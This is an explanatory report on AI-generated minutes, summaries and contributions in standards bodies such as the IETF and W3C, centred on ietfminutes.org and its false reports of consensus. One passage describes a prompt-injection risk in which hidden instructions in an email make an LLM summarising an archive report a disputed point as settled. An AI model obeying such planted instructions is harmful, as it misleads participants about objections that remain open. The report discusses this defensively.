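# AI-Generated Summaries and Classifications in Consensus Standards Bodies: Review, Accountability and the Limits of Human Oversight

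## How standards bodies reach consensus and where AI output enters

A standards body develops technical or procedural standards through committees or working groups of stakeholders, such as manufacturers, network operators, governments and consumer groups. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop standards for most of industry. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols that carry data across the internet. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the formats that browsers read, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) develops policy for domain names. All of them aim to decide by consensus, though some also hold votes during the process.

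Following a standard is usually voluntary, but the choice can have legal weight. In the European Union, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of EU law. So it matters how committees of unelected experts justify their decisions. Hallensleben (2025), writing in *Generative AI and international standardization* as chair of the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, gives the usual answer that standardisation gets its legitimacy from working until nearly everyone can agree and from including the full range of people a standard will affect. On this account, standardisation is not democratic, even though it involves voting.

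Both are claims about what happened in a process, and most of the evidence for them consists of clerical records: minutes, summaries of comments, and tables of replies. AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs), now produce some of these records. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and then generate or label text on request. Participants also use these systems to write their submissions.

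### From draft to published standard

A proposed standard for the connector on a home battery charger, to take an invented example, would follow the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), which this year became a single set of procedures for both organisations. The proposal first goes to a ballot of the committee's National Bodies, the standards organisations that each represent a country. Active members (P-members) must vote, while observers (O-members) may comment. The project starts if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least four of them, or five in a larger committee, also promise to provide experts to do the work.

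Once the experts have written and agreed on a working draft, the committee has eight to sixteen weeks to comment. This is the main stage at which national objections are considered. Within four weeks of the deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes discussing them at a meeting, circulating a revised draft, or moving to the next stage. If it proposes to skip the meeting, it must show what action it took on each comment, and two dissenting P-members can still force a meeting. The committee has to respond to every comment, and the disposition of comments records what it did with each one and why.

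When the chair judges that the committee has reached consensus, all National Bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the text. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Unless the text passes without technical changes, a six-week vote on a final draft follows, with the same thresholds. Then ISO or IEC publishes the standard. A National Body that disputes a decision has eight weeks to appeal.

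The IETF has much less formal structure. It has no formal members, and people take part as individuals. Under *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998), someone posts a draft, a working group debates it (mostly on a public mailing list), and the chair eventually issues a "last call" for objections, which normally lasts two weeks. If rough consensus holds, the chair passes the document to an area director, who oversees a cluster of working groups. The area directors make up most of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards for publication in the RFC series. Disputes go up through the same levels under the IESG's *Statement on the Conflict Resolution and Appeals Processes* (2025). They can then go to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which asks for appeals within two months of the day the decision became public (IAB, 2026).

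In both systems the chair judges consensus, and an ISO or IEC chair has no vote. That chair must also ensure at meetings that all points of view are "adequately summarized", a duty that existed before software could do the summarising. An official called the secretary in IEC and the committee manager in ISO does the writing. A secretariat is generally the permanent staff who support committees, keep records and supply tools. ISO and IEC divide this work between a National Body, which runs each committee's secretariat, and central offices in Geneva, which circulate the ballots.

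At the IETF, a small secretariat handles administration, and a volunteer often takes the minutes. A document editor, usually someone other than the chair, must keep the text faithful to what the group decided. The 1998 rules make the chair "and/or" the secretary responsible for ensuring that minutes are taken. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), an August draft proposed to replace those rules, names only the chair.

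### How consensus differs from a vote

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, which people tend to forget. Consensus does not require unanimity. Mark Nottingham, a long-time IETF participant, points out that the EU's standardisation regulation uses nearly the same words, and that United States government guidance also calls for general agreement short of unanimity, with objections considered through fair and open processes.

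Suppose one delegation still maintains, after discussion, that the charger connector can spark when someone pulls it out under load. This is a sustained objection in the everyday sense: a reasoned objection that the delegation keeps up and the committee must answer. The committee's leadership then decides whether an important part of the concerned interests supports it. If not, the leadership records the objection in the minutes or other records and continues. If so, it must try in good faith to resolve the objection. It may still proceed if that attempt fails, because the right to a hearing does not include a veto.

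Voting thresholds decide the two later ballots, regardless of sustained opposition. Even so, ISO and IEC count a negative vote only if it comes with technical comments, so the reasons for it still have to reach somebody.

The IETF's rough consensus requires less agreement and, on one reading, more argument, because the group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of how this should work. A chair may declare rough consensus despite a continuing objection if the group has truly considered it and made an informed decision that it can be answered or is too minor to stop the work. The objector is entitled to a reasoned explanation, and counting supporters cannot replace any of these steps.

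Resnick illustrates the idea with a working group of more than 100 people who broadly support a protocol. A few participants warn that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. Nobody replies. At last call, 100 people write in to say the document is ready. The group still lacks even rough consensus because the issue remains open.

Resnick then reverses the numbers. An objector whose point the group has already answered recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to repeat it on the list. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may now go ahead with about five people in favour and a hundred against. IETF participants also customarily hum for or against an option instead of raising hands, because a hum helps the chair see where to start the discussion and is harder to mistake for a vote count.

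Resnick concedes that IETF practice does not fully match this description, and the formal rules do not either. Bradner wrote that the "dominant view" should generally prevail, that 51% is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough. Salz and colleagues keep the "dominant view" standard but drop the percentages. Under both versions, if 100 people were in a meeting and only a few people on the mailing list disagree with its outcome, the chair should treat the consensus as verified. This is compatible with Resnick's first example only if those few have raised nothing that the meeting left unanswered. To find that out, someone has to read what they wrote or an accurate account of it.

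### Why people rely on the record

Hardly anyone can follow all of a standards body's discussions. According to a BTW Media commentary, the IETF's mailing lists carried 138,303 messages in 2025, nearly 380 a day, from 4,457 people, and had roughly 50,000 subscribed addresses. In the IETF's 2024 survey, people who only monitored or read the lists reported spending a median of two hours a week on the IETF. They depend on someone else's account of what happened, as do delegates who missed a meeting and engineers who open the archive five years later to find out why the group rejected an alternative.

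Some participants probably depend on summaries more than others. Hallensleben notes that large companies can pay people to work on standards full time, while experts from universities and civil society fit it around other duties. People with less time have more reason to rely on a summary and are less able to check it against a recording or a long thread.

The record also controls what people can do next. At the IETF, decisions reached in a meeting on matters that the mailing list has not discussed must go back to the list for review, and many reviewers there will know the meeting only through its minutes. Bradner also tells chairs to have the main arguments and the outcome of a discussion summarised and archived, to prevent repetition. A chair may then turn away "old" input, meaning input on a resolved topic that adds no new information. This is a sensible rule for a busy group, but if the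 summary wrongly describes an objection as settled, the objector may have trouble reopening it.

Accurate minutes matter more at ISO and IEC, because the secretary must destroy any recording or transcript once the minutes are approved. ISO/IEC tie sustained opposition to views expressed at "minuted meetings". The secretary has four weeks to circulate the minutes, which stand as approved if nobody comments in the next four weeks. On the slowest permitted timetable, they become final eight weeks after the meeting, just as the period for appealing against its decisions ends. An objector who discovers a gap later has personal notes and colleagues' memories to set against the approved minutes.

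### Three entry points for AI

AI output can enter this process as a record made for the body, a contribution submitted to it, or a private aid to reading its papers. The same software may do all three jobs, but who sees the output and who has a chance to correct it depends on which job it is doing.

Records made for the body include minutes, summaries of discussions and sorted comments. One way to sort comments is theme mapping, in which the system assigns each comment to one or more themes from a fixed list. ISO/IEC already permit authorised AI tools to help prepare minutes. These records carry the body's authority, so an error in them reaches everyone. But the body normally shows them to participants, who have a procedure for raising any mistakes they spot.

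Submissions are drafts, mailing-list messages and comments that a participant writes with AI, or that an AI agent (a system that acts with some autonomy) posts by itself. Each arrives as one party's position, and other participants can argue with it. Consensus procedures have some resistance to sheer volume, since a thousand copies of an answered objection still count as one answered objection. But in Resnick's example, the chair exposed the hundred recruits by asking each for further information and getting no reply. An LLM can now write a plausible technical reply in seconds, with almost no effort from the recruit. The chair's question is still reasonable, but getting a reply no longer shows that the sender has a reason for the objection, and the group has to spend time working out which replies have substance.

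Private reading is the hardest of the three to observe. A participant pastes a long thread or a 90-page draft into a chatbot, reads the summary and decides whether to speak. Nobody else sees the summary, so nobody can correct it. If it omits a clause that would have worried the participant, the participant says nothing, and silence often counts as agreement. ISO and IEC committees approve minutes this way, and they also approve questions they expect to be uncontroversial if nobody objects within four weeks. BTW Media lists six possible explanations for a quiet mailing list, including agreement, exhaustion and inattention. A confident but incomplete private summary is another, and other participants cannot distinguish it from the rest.

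### What a summary can get wrong

In the connector example, a delegate says at the meeting that the connector may spark under load and asks for test data before the text moves on. A summary can misreport this in several ways. Mentioning a laboratory result that nobody reported is fabrication, and crediting the remark to a different delegation is misattribution. Overstatement makes a claim stronger than the speaker made it, for instance by turning "may spark" into "is unsafe" or another delegate's grudging "we could live with this" into support. An omission is a point made in the source but missing from the summary or classification.

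Omission deserves the most attention in a consensus process. Suppose the committee receives 40 comments on the connector, of which 39 are in favour and one is a sustained objection on safety. A summary that leaves out any one comment is 97.5% complete. Leaving out a favourable comment does little harm, but leaving out the objection hides the only comment that the committee must answer.

Omitting the one opposing comment might not change the result of a ballot. If the comments were votes, 39 to 1 would clear both ISO/IEC thresholds, since 2.5% against is far below a quarter. But the comment could be decisive at the committee stage, where the chair has to judge whether serious opposition remains. Even if the chair concluded that it didn't represent an important interest, the committee would still have to respond to it and record it. The percentage of comments a summary covers, however high,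 is therefore a poor measure of whether the summary is fit for this use.

Human minute-takers also leave things out. In a companion piece on humming, BTW Media describes IETF minutes that range from near-transcripts to sparse bullet points, and warns that minutes covering only the chosen direction leave no record of why anyone opposed it. A tired volunteer may produce worse minutes than a current LLM. The useful comparison is therefore between the records a group would get with AI and those it gets now, with some check on each.

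The usual check is for a person to review machine-generated output before anyone relies on it. The known weakness of this check is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what it leaves out, which experiments have measured in other settings. Even without that bias, omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch. A fabricated test result or a wrong name appears in the text, where someone may notice it. But if a summary of 40 comments omits one objection, the other 39 entries can all be accurate, and the reviewer has nothing to question without going back to the comments. The person most likely to notice the omission is the one who raised the objection, if that person reads the summary in time.

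## Automatically generated meeting minutes at the IETF

On October 11, 2025, Eric Rescorla emailed the IETF's working group chairs about ietfminutes.org, a website where an LLM writes the minutes of their meetings. The site already covered meetings back to November 2021, and Rescorla planned to add the next one, in Montreal that November, soon after it ended, once the transcripts were available. Rescorla, a security engineer who chaired no working group, had built the site as a side project. Chairs could copy the minutes, correct them or ignore them. *I automatically generated minutes for five years of IETF meetings*, Rescorla's post on the blog Educated Guesswork, openly describes the project's faults, and people who tried the site described their experiences on the mailing lists.

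### Why the volunteers' minutes were poor

The IETF's rules call for an account of each session's discussion, including any decisions, but it has no professional minute-takers. The chair opens the session by asking for a volunteer and keeps asking until someone agrees. According to Educated Guesswork, the results are predictably bad. Volunteers have no training, so they mishear or miss things. They can hardly join the discussion while typing, and when they do speak, the minutes have a gap unless someone else takes notes for them.

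*Automatic Minutes Generation* (Rescorla, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), a draft dated four days before the announcement, adds that newcomers struggle to tell who is speaking. Volunteers also don't know whether the group wants a full narrative or only the decisions. Many end up writing something close to a transcript. Martin Thomson (2025) explained in a mailing-list message that short minutes are more valuable, but writing everything down is easier because it is hard to know during a discussion which remarks will matter.

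People at the IETF had hoped for a technical solution for some time. In the training slides *Meeting minutes and tools*, Jethanandani (2019) asked whether recordings and transcription tools could replace minute-taking. By 2025 the IETF was publishing video of its sessions with automatic transcripts. Many people Rescorla knew trusted the minutes so little that they went straight to the video. At a working group meeting in Zurich, he and others proposed declaring the transcripts to be the minutes. The proposal was unpopular, and after reading some transcripts more closely, Rescorla had some sympathy with the objectors. The following week he had another meeting to attend and wanted a distraction, so he started work on ietfminutes.org.

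### From recording to published page

Most of the system is ordinary software. Meetecho, the IETF's conferencing system, records each session and later produces a transcript. A scheduled program checks the proceedings page of the datatracker, the IETF's web tool for drafts, agendas and meeting materials, to find sessions that have no generated minutes yet. It works out the transcript's address from the link to the session's recording and downloads the transcript. It then sends the transcript to an LLM with a short set of instructions, saves the response and rebuilds the website.

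The LLM only turns the transcript into minutes. Rescorla began with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and switched to Google's Gemini Flash, which was cheaper and much faster. He thought both did a reasonable job. Saving the LLM's output was mainly a way to avoid waiting for it again, but without a saved copy, the minutes could also change slightly whenever someone rebuilt the site. The process doesn't include checking the minutes against the transcript or the video before they go online.

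The transcripts are rough, consisting of blocks of text with start times but no speakers' names. Rescorla reproduces the opening of one session, in which jokes, a request for a note-taker and the date of the next meeting all run together. The speaker settles on a Wednesday in December, asks whether anyone has any great objections, and moves on. The text doesn't show whether the participants agreed or were still finding their seats. That matters little for a meeting date, but chairs also ask for objections this way on technical questions.

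### Consensus that nobody declared

The instructions call for bullet points on the main discussion and, where applicable, sections on decisions, action items and next steps. The LLM should be concise but capture all the important technical discussion. The instructions also include reminders that IETF participants are individuals who don't represent their companies, and that "consensus is not judged in IETF meetings; it is established separately." The LLM may mention a poll of the room or the sense of those present.

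This second reminder reflects the rule that the mailing list must confirm what a meeting decides. The minutes still recorded consensus on points where the chairs had declared none, which Rescorla describes as a persistent problem. He and Mark Nottingham spent some time rewording the instructions, but the results were still not as good as they had hoped.

Rescorla doesn't say what caused it. The transcripts probably contributed, since a chair who asks for objections, hears none and moves on sounds a lot like a chair declaring agreement. The instructions may also conflict, because they require a section on decisions but include a statement that the meeting doesn't judge consensus. They contain nothing about objections, so an LLM could follow them exactly and still leave out an unanswered objection as unimportant, then list the disputed proposal under "Decisions".

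Suppose a working group discusses whether its protocol should encrypt a certain field by default. Eight people speak, two of them firmly against, and the chair says the discussion will continue on the mailing list. The generated minutes report consensus to encrypt by default. This isn't binding until the list confirms it, but people who missed the meeting will read that the question is more or less settled and may not think it worth raising. IETF rules allow a chair to let a large meeting's consensus outweigh a few objections on the list. If the two opponents object there, a chair who relies on the minutes could apply this rule and treat a consensus that never existed as confirmed.

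### Other errors, and why fixes were hard to test

The remaining errors were mostly easier to see. The minutes gave Martin Thomson's name as "Martin Thompson" and Eric Rescorla's as "Eric Griswold". They sometimes credited remarks to the wrong person, such as crediting Rich Salz's to Rescorla. They garbled technical terms, writing "Quick" for QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic, often after spelling it correctly the first time. Some of these errors may come from the transcripts, although the LLM corrected the transcript's mistakes in places.

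Alan DeKok looked at the minutes for the groups he follows and judged them 99% correct, with some acronyms and specialist terms needing a touch-up. He also found them clearer than most handwritten minutes. Rescorla (2025) quotes and answers his message in the thread *PSA: Automatic Minutes Generation*. DeKok's assessment is one reader's impression, and Rescorla's post gives no error rates to compare with it. Minutes that are 99% correct can also still misreport consensus, since a false report of consensus could be the only error in a hundred statements.

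Rescorla did fix one fault completely. The LLM sometimes wrapped its answer in formatting marks that would have made the page display as raw code, so he added a step that strips them out. This works because ordinary software can recognise the marks. He could only address false reports of consensus, which such software can't recognise, by changing the LLM's instructions, and he found it hard to tell whether a change had helped. New wording that improves the minutes of one session may make those of another worse. The output also varies between runs with the same transcript and instructions, so one good result is weak evidence that the new wording is better.

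A single clean retry is weak evidence that a change has worked. Suppose a session's minutes contain a false consensus in one run out of five. A change that does nothing will still appear to work 80% of the time on a single retry. It would take 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of an ineffective change producing that result fell below 5%. Each run takes perhaps tens of seconds, but somebody who knows what happened in the meeting has to read all 14 results, and then repeat the exercise for other sessions.

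Rescorla compares the task to statistical process control and suggests testing different instructions against each other. He suspects that the professional solution is to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the task), but wasn't sure he had the energy. When users told him that some minutes didn't seem quite right, he had no way to fix the particular defect. This describes the models of autumn 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make testing easier, because the rarer a fault is, the more runs it takes to show that a change has reduced it.

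### What note-takers made of it

Rescorla ended up posting minutes while the Montreal meeting was still going on, so Chris Lemmons could try them there. Lemmons took notes as normal for one session and compared them with the generated minutes while his memory was fresh. He reported that the minutes had slightly mischaracterised some conversations, though no worse than a person would. Their mistakes differed from his, so he could correct his notes wherever the tool had done better.

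This is the most encouraging result in the thread, and it depends on Lemmons having written his own notes first. If he and the tool had each independently missed one point in ten, only about one point in a hundred would have been missing from both records. Real errors overlap more than this, since a mumbled remark is hard for both a person and a tool to catch. But the IETF gets this benefit only if a volunteer still takes notes, and Rescorla's aim was to stop conscripting volunteers. Suresh Krishnan, who also co-wrote the draft, described a different intended use, in which the chairs edit the generated text as necessary and upload it as the official minutes. A chair who does this may have only memory to check the text against.

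Phillip Hallam-Baker (2025), who had also been taking notes that week, was more sceptical. He argued that exchanges at the microphone often begin with a vague question and a vague answer, and only gradually reach a common understanding. Minutes should record that understanding, and he doubted that an LLM could capture it accurately. Rescorla (2025) replied that people could judge for themselves, because the site had minutes from more than ten past meetings. That seems fair, but judging them takes more work than the reply suggests, because minutes that record the wrong conclusion can still read well, and only someone who attended the meeting or watches the video can spot the error.

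### The datatracker proposal

Rifaat Shekh-Yusef asked whether chairs could correct the minutes on the site. Rescorla (2025) answered that they could propose changes to the underlying files, but that he wouldn't know whose changes to approve. If the site isn't corrected, however, a chair might remove a false claim of consensus from the official minutes while the original stays online. Rescorla thought that if enough people relied on the site for this to be a real problem, the right answer was probably to build the function into the datatracker. On November 4, Orie Steele (2025) filed a proposal for this with the datatracker's developers, arguing that people needed to be able to correct and clarify minutes.

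In their draft, Rescorla, Thomson and colleagues had already asked the IETF LLC, the company that handles the IETF's administration, to have the datatracker fetch each session's transcript and offer it to the chairs as candidate minutes. The chairs could then approve, correct or annotate it. The request concerned raw transcripts, not LLM summaries, and much of the debate was about whether a transcript can serve as minutes.

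Joel Halpern (2025) objected in the thread *New draft: draft-rescorla-auto-minutes-00* that transcripts don't highlight decisions and action points, which he considers the main purpose of minutes. Resnick (2025), whose account of rough consensus the IETF published in 2014, wanted the proceedings to include every transcript, and separate minutes to give short summaries and conclusions. Brian Carpenter (2025) thought the existing rules already required the right things and welcomed a tool that would make them easier to follow. Glenn Deen (2025) supported the idea but warned that smaller meetings between the main ones often have poor audio, and that the recordings are on YouTube, which the IETF doesn't control.

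Kyle Rose (2025) shared Halpern's view of what minutes are for, but pointed out that an earlier discussion had found no consensus on it. He suggested feeding a corrected transcript back into an LLM to list the decisions, a task he thought LLMs were pretty good at. Halpern replied that tools could not yet do this accurately enough to save work, but might in a few years. Jay Daley (2025), the IETF's executive director, wanted to keep transcripts and minutes distinct so that the IETF could replace old transcripts as the technology improved.

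Experience with ietfminutes.org supports Halpern over Rose on this point, at least for 2025. The critics most wanted minutes to record decisions, but the generated minutes had a persistent fault of recording agreement that the chairs had not declared.

The outcome of these proposals is less clear. DeKok had also suggested adding generated minutes to the standard workflow as preliminary minutes. Rescorla offered to help the IETF's tools team with this, but didn't know how the IETF would decide whether to do it. It is unclear whether the team took up Steele's proposal. The draft on transcripts was due to expire on April 10, 2026, as such drafts do after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. Salz, who is an author of the revised working group rules, had asked whether the revision could cover the question. Its August 2026 text still makes the chair responsible for ensuring that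 someone takes minutes.

### The once-over

All these plans leave the final check to the chair. Rescorla didn't intend the site to replace the official minutes, and in his post he recommends giving the text at least "a once-over to fix any glitches" before submitting it. He also promises not to judge anyone who submits it unchanged.

A skim should catch errors such as "Quick" and "Martin Thompson", because both look wrong to anyone who knows the field. A false report of consensus is harder to notice because it reads like an ordinary sentence and appears where readers expect one. To catch it, or a missing objection, a reviewer has to remember the meeting or return to the recording. Chairs are well placed to spot a false report of consensus if they read the sentence, because they know whether they declared one.

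The same post gives a reason to doubt that chairs will read the minutes closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, wrote most of the software behind the site, and Rescorla admits that he reviewed it only lightly. He fears that this is the future of AI-assisted programming, because "it's very difficult to maintain attention when reviewing big PRs" (pull requests, or batches of proposed changes to code). Minutes are much shorter, but a chair also has to review text that is mostly right and that the chair didn't write. Official minutes also have higher stakes than Rescorla's code, which he could review lightly because the worst likely outcome was a faulty website.

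Chairs don't always review minutes written by people, either. David Schinazi (2025), a working group chair, wrote that he had stopped doing so and now just imports the notes and clicks "submit". He has never had a complaint, because in his view nobody reads the minutes. Thomson likewise reported that chairs often approve transcript-style minutes unmodified, and asked the draft's critics what they would do about it. These are only two accounts, both from people arguing for automation. But chairs who already skip this review are unlikely to become more thorough when the text arrives finished and well written.

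Schinazi would say this hardly matters, because he searches the video transcript to find out what people said and looks for decisions on the mailing list, where the group has to confirm them anyway. This probably works for someone who follows a group closely, but it works less well for people who depend on minutes because they have no time to search a recording or read a long thread. If DeKok is right that the generated minutes are clearer than most handwritten ones, they may also attract more readers, so each error would mislead more people.

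Ted Hardie (2025), who has produced minutes from transcripts himself, wanted a stricter rule. He proposed that chairs "must then review the minutes for errors or omissions" and publish the result as a draft for the working group to review. Making the chair's review mandatory might have little effect on a chair who has stopped reading minutes. Sending a draft to the group seems more useful, because the people whose objections might be missing would have a chance to see it.

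### Better inputs

Rescorla's other proposed remedies mostly give the LLM more information. Meetecho receives separate audio from the chair, the presenter, the room microphones and the remote participants, but its transcript discards this information. Restoring it would identify remote speakers exactly, because they have to register. People in the room join a software queue before they speak, so the person at its head is usually the one talking, though some people cut in or swap places. The draft therefore calls for training so that chairs keep the queue accurate. Chairs are harder to identify because a group may have two and they seldom give their names, so telling them apart might require voice recognition. The agenda and the chair's introductions would help identify presenters.

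He would also supply the attendee list, the slides and documents under discussion, and a glossary of common terms. A better speech-to-text system might improve the transcript itself, but he wanted audio files for that, and the IETF wasn't making them available. Hardie's experience suggests that better transcription matters, since IETF participants use many acronyms and speak with a wide range of accents, and automatic transcription struggles with both.

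These measures would probably remove most of the wrong names and misheard terms. Anyone in the group would recognize "Eric Griswold" as a mistake. An LLM that picks names from the attendance list should make fewer errors, but each remaining one would credit a real participant with someone else's remark, and someone skimming the minutes would probably miss it.

None of this deals directly with false consensus. Labelling the chair's speech would help most, because declaring consensus is the chair's job, and the LLM could then be told to report consensus only where the chair had declared it. The LLM would still have to interpret what the chair said. To avoid this, Hallam-Baker suggested that whoever is chairing record the definitive actions in a supplement to the AI summary. The datatracker already handles shows of hands in a similar way, with Meetecho collecting the results and passing them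 on without an LLM. The supplement might take a chair a minute or two per decision, and the LLM could be told to leave decisions out of its summary.

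## AI-written contributions and AI agents at the IETF, W3C and ICANN

Contributions that participants write with AI are harder for a working group to deal with than bad minutes, which it can correct once somebody spots the error. Each contribution arrives as one person's view, and the others have to decide whether it deserves an answer. On February 7, 2026, Nick Hilliard complained on the IETF's general discussion list that a couple of his working groups had been getting "AI slop emails" (Hilliard, 2026, *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*). He said the messages were badly thought through and looked as if someone had pasted them from an LLM. He described the follow-ups as oddly polite and said they either conceded basic misunderstandings or denied that anything had been wrong. He suspected that people were feeding a group's discussions to an LLM, asking it to deal with the queries,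 and pasting the output back.

The thread grew to more than 80 messages, many of them about disclosure. Hilliard had asked whether the IETF had any general guidelines for using LLMs constructively, and John Levine replied that he didn't think so. W3C and ICANN had related disputes that spring. Few participants in those disputes denied that AI helps some people take part, especially those who struggle with English. They disagreed about how much extra reading this may impose on everyone else, and about whether readers can still tell whose opinion a message expresses.

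### Seconds to write, hours to read

Hilliard worried most about the imbalance of effort. A person needs time to write a considered reply, but an LLM can produce a reply in seconds, whether useful or worthless. Experts then have to review it, often against complex, specialist documents, and he expected this to burn them out. Kathleen Moriarty answered that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments. When she is, AI-generated work usually takes her significantly longer to review than work they wrote themselves.

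The work of writing used to limit how often people could waste each other's time. Suppose a message takes 30 readers ten minutes each, or five hours in total, whether the sender spent an hour writing it or two minutes generating it. Someone who writes each message can send four in an afternoon, but someone who generates them can send 120, which would take the readers 600 hours.

The effort of writing a message was also a rough signal that the sender cared about the subject and knew something about it. Without that signal, an IETF group has to read the whole message, because even 900 words of mostly padding may contain an objection that the group must address.

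One answer is for readers to use LLMs as well. Eduardo Chongkan, a participant in a W3C group on digital credentials, said he expected most people in 2026 to paste a long message into an AI tool instead of reading it. Marcus Engvall (2026) replied that this loses information. If one person uses an LLM to approximate what they mean and another uses one to summarise the result, the original intent may be lost. In the connector example, the delegate's LLM could expand a worry that the plug "may spark when someone pulls it out under load" into a page on safety considerations, and a reader's LLM could then report only that the delegate "raised general safety concerns". The committee would lose the specific objection it needed to answer.

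### A writer and a reader compare notes

*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) describes both sides of an encounter over AI-written contributions. Chong Feng, who takes part in several working groups and isn't a native English speaker, had described using AI to express independently developed ideas. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin had flagged the output as LLM-generated and stopped engaging. The two then worked through the problem together in a July 2026 draft and a revision dated August 6. The document covers emails, slides, and comments in other discussion tools, but not the text of drafts and standards.

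Farrell first lists signs of AI text, such as excessive praise for the previous message and frequent use of words like "seam" and "dimensions". He is more disturbed by the lack of uncertainty. People using AI tools don't seem to ask others what they meant, perhaps because the tool picks a likely meaning and treats it as given. Some replies also arrive faster than a person could have written them. Readers can't see how much checking the sender did, so Farrell concludes that the only rational response is to treat such messages like spam. He concedes that this won't scale if more people use the tools, or if the signs disappear.

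Feng's workflow is more careful than the one Hilliard suspected. An AI assistant scans the mailing lists for relevant threads, and Feng reads the original messages and forms a position. The assistant may argue against that position to test it, and then writes a draft in English. Feng checks the draft, sometimes over several rounds, by asking "does this say what I meant" rather than whether it reads well. The drafts tend to hedge where Feng wants to commit. Feng sends every message personally and takes full responsibility for it.

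Feng justifies this division of labour by claiming that AI systems can't originate ideas, now or in future. That claim was already doubtful by mid-2026, but the workflow doesn't depend on it. When a chair asks whether a participant objects, the group needs to know what that participant thinks, even if an LLM could have thought of something better.

The fidelity check has an advantage over a chair's review of minutes, since Feng knows exactly what the text should convey. But people doing this check must judge fine shades of meaning in a language they find difficult. Someone who needs help writing idiomatic English may not notice that the draft has changed "we would prefer another option" to "we cannot support this". Farrell and Feng list such drift among the risks, along with people who ask an AI tool what to believe and sign the result. Readers may not be able to tell the two apart, which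 harms careful users like Feng.

If Farrell ignores a message because an LLM wrote it, he may ignore a valid objection. A chair who did the same could not claim that the group had considered the objection. Individual readers can skip such messages, but someone in the group still has to read them.

The joint recommendations are modest. Participants should form a position before using AI, check the output for fidelity and be open about how they work. Anyone who suspects AI use should be able to ask about it on the list, without accusing the sender. The authors are surer that the IETF needs guidelines, because without them people might lose confidence in email discussion. They disagree on whether it would be good for AI-assisted messages to become indistinguishable from others. Their whole conclusion is "It's too early to say really."

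Such drafts don't commit the IETF to anything unless a working group adopts them, as APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) points out, and Farrell doesn't expect this one to become an RFC. The August version also records comments from the discussion list. One participant's LLM had described the debate as "constructive rather than polarised". This may have been accurate about the tone, but it would not help someone find out which objections remained open.

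### Asking an LLM what a group decided

Mark Nottingham raised questions and offered tools when he spoke at the IETF's 126th meeting, in Vienna. His *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* described groups flooded with AI-generated drafts and some bots that appeared to be taking part with little or no supervision. He argued that because the IETF's authority comes from its pool of expertise, its openness to anyone may now be a vulnerability. He also thought AI could be "really good" for helping busy people catch up with a group, for understanding an issue, and for translation in both directions.

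Nottingham's first tool, ietf-llm, is about 22,000 lines of code and gathers IETF material for an LLM to query. This can include mailing lists, meeting transcripts, drafts, ballots and published RFCs. A participant can run the tool on a personal computer, connect to a shared copy, or export the files to another AI product. Nottingham suggests asking it what is going on in a working group, or what objections a proposal is likely to meet given the concerns people have raised before. The second question could be very useful, because a proposer could address an objection before anyone has to repeat it. He also suggests asking for a review of a meeting that describes any bias by its chairs. I would be much more cautious about relying on that answer, since a mistake could damage a chair's reputation.

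His second tool, ietf-skill, consists of written instructions that an AI system loads before doing IETF work. One set covers how to interpret a group's decisions before making claims about them. Its first norm is that an issue that feels resolved may not be, because agreement among the most vocal participants doesn't settle it until a chair declares consensus. Polls only give a sense of the room. A point isn't necessarily open just because the chair hasn't called consensus on it, and a declared consensus can still be reopened, since nothing is final until the last call. Agreement in one working group isn't agreement across the IETF. Under other norms, the system should not infer a company's position from an email address, treat an unadopted draft as official, or assume that every RFC is a consensus standard.

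These norms address the false reports of consensus on ietfminutes.org, but it is unclear whether they work. Nottingham had already helped Eric Rescorla reword similar instructions for that site, with disappointing results, and his talk gave no test results for the new ones. An LLM using ietf-llm can use more than a transcript without speakers' names, because it can look for the chair's declaration on the mailing list. But neither the norms he presented nor the instructions for ietfminutes.org include an instruction to search for unanswered objections.

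Reading the archive through an LLM also creates a security risk. Farrell and Feng warn that someone could hide instructions to AI tools in the formatted version of an email, which the web archive might not display. The instructions might tell an LLM to describe a disputed point as settled. Anyone relying on a summary could then get the false account, and people reading the message in the archive would see nothing odd. Farrell and Feng observe that users of AI tools have to guard against hidden instructions anyway. But a public list that accepts mail from anyone gives an attacker an easy way to distribute them.

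Another set of instructions in ietf-skill covers contributions. The AI may draft a message, but a person must send it and be able to defend it, not just approve it. The text should be terse, cite only real sources, stay on the question and disclose how closely someone supervised the AI. These instructions take almost no effort to adopt and would help a careful user with weak English. They won't affect people who don't install them, probably including most of those Hilliard was complaining about.

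### The W3C Advisory Board's Note

W3C has gone somewhat further than the IETF. Its Advisory Board, which advises W3C's staff on strategy and process, published a short Note on March 24, 2026. W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work* calls it the board's first public position statement and presents it as a collaboration between people with opposing views of AI. Hidde de Vries calls himself an AI sceptic and describes his co-author Elena Lape as much more optimistic.

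The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) lists three areas where benefits may outweigh risks. LLMs can help people with deep expertise build demonstrations and tests quickly, so a group can look at working examples during a meeting. They can check spelling, edit text and answer questions about a standard to expose its gaps. They are also good at suggesting names for new features. In each case, someone can check the result fairly easily, by running the test or rejecting the name.

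The risks of using LLMs include copyright infringement, leaks of members' confidential information and environmental harm. LLM text may also contain subtle falsehoods. The board argues that LLMs are unlikely to help much with something that doesn't exist yet, because their training data often lacks the latest discussions. A tool like ietf-llm could supply those discussions from the archive, which would weaken this objection.

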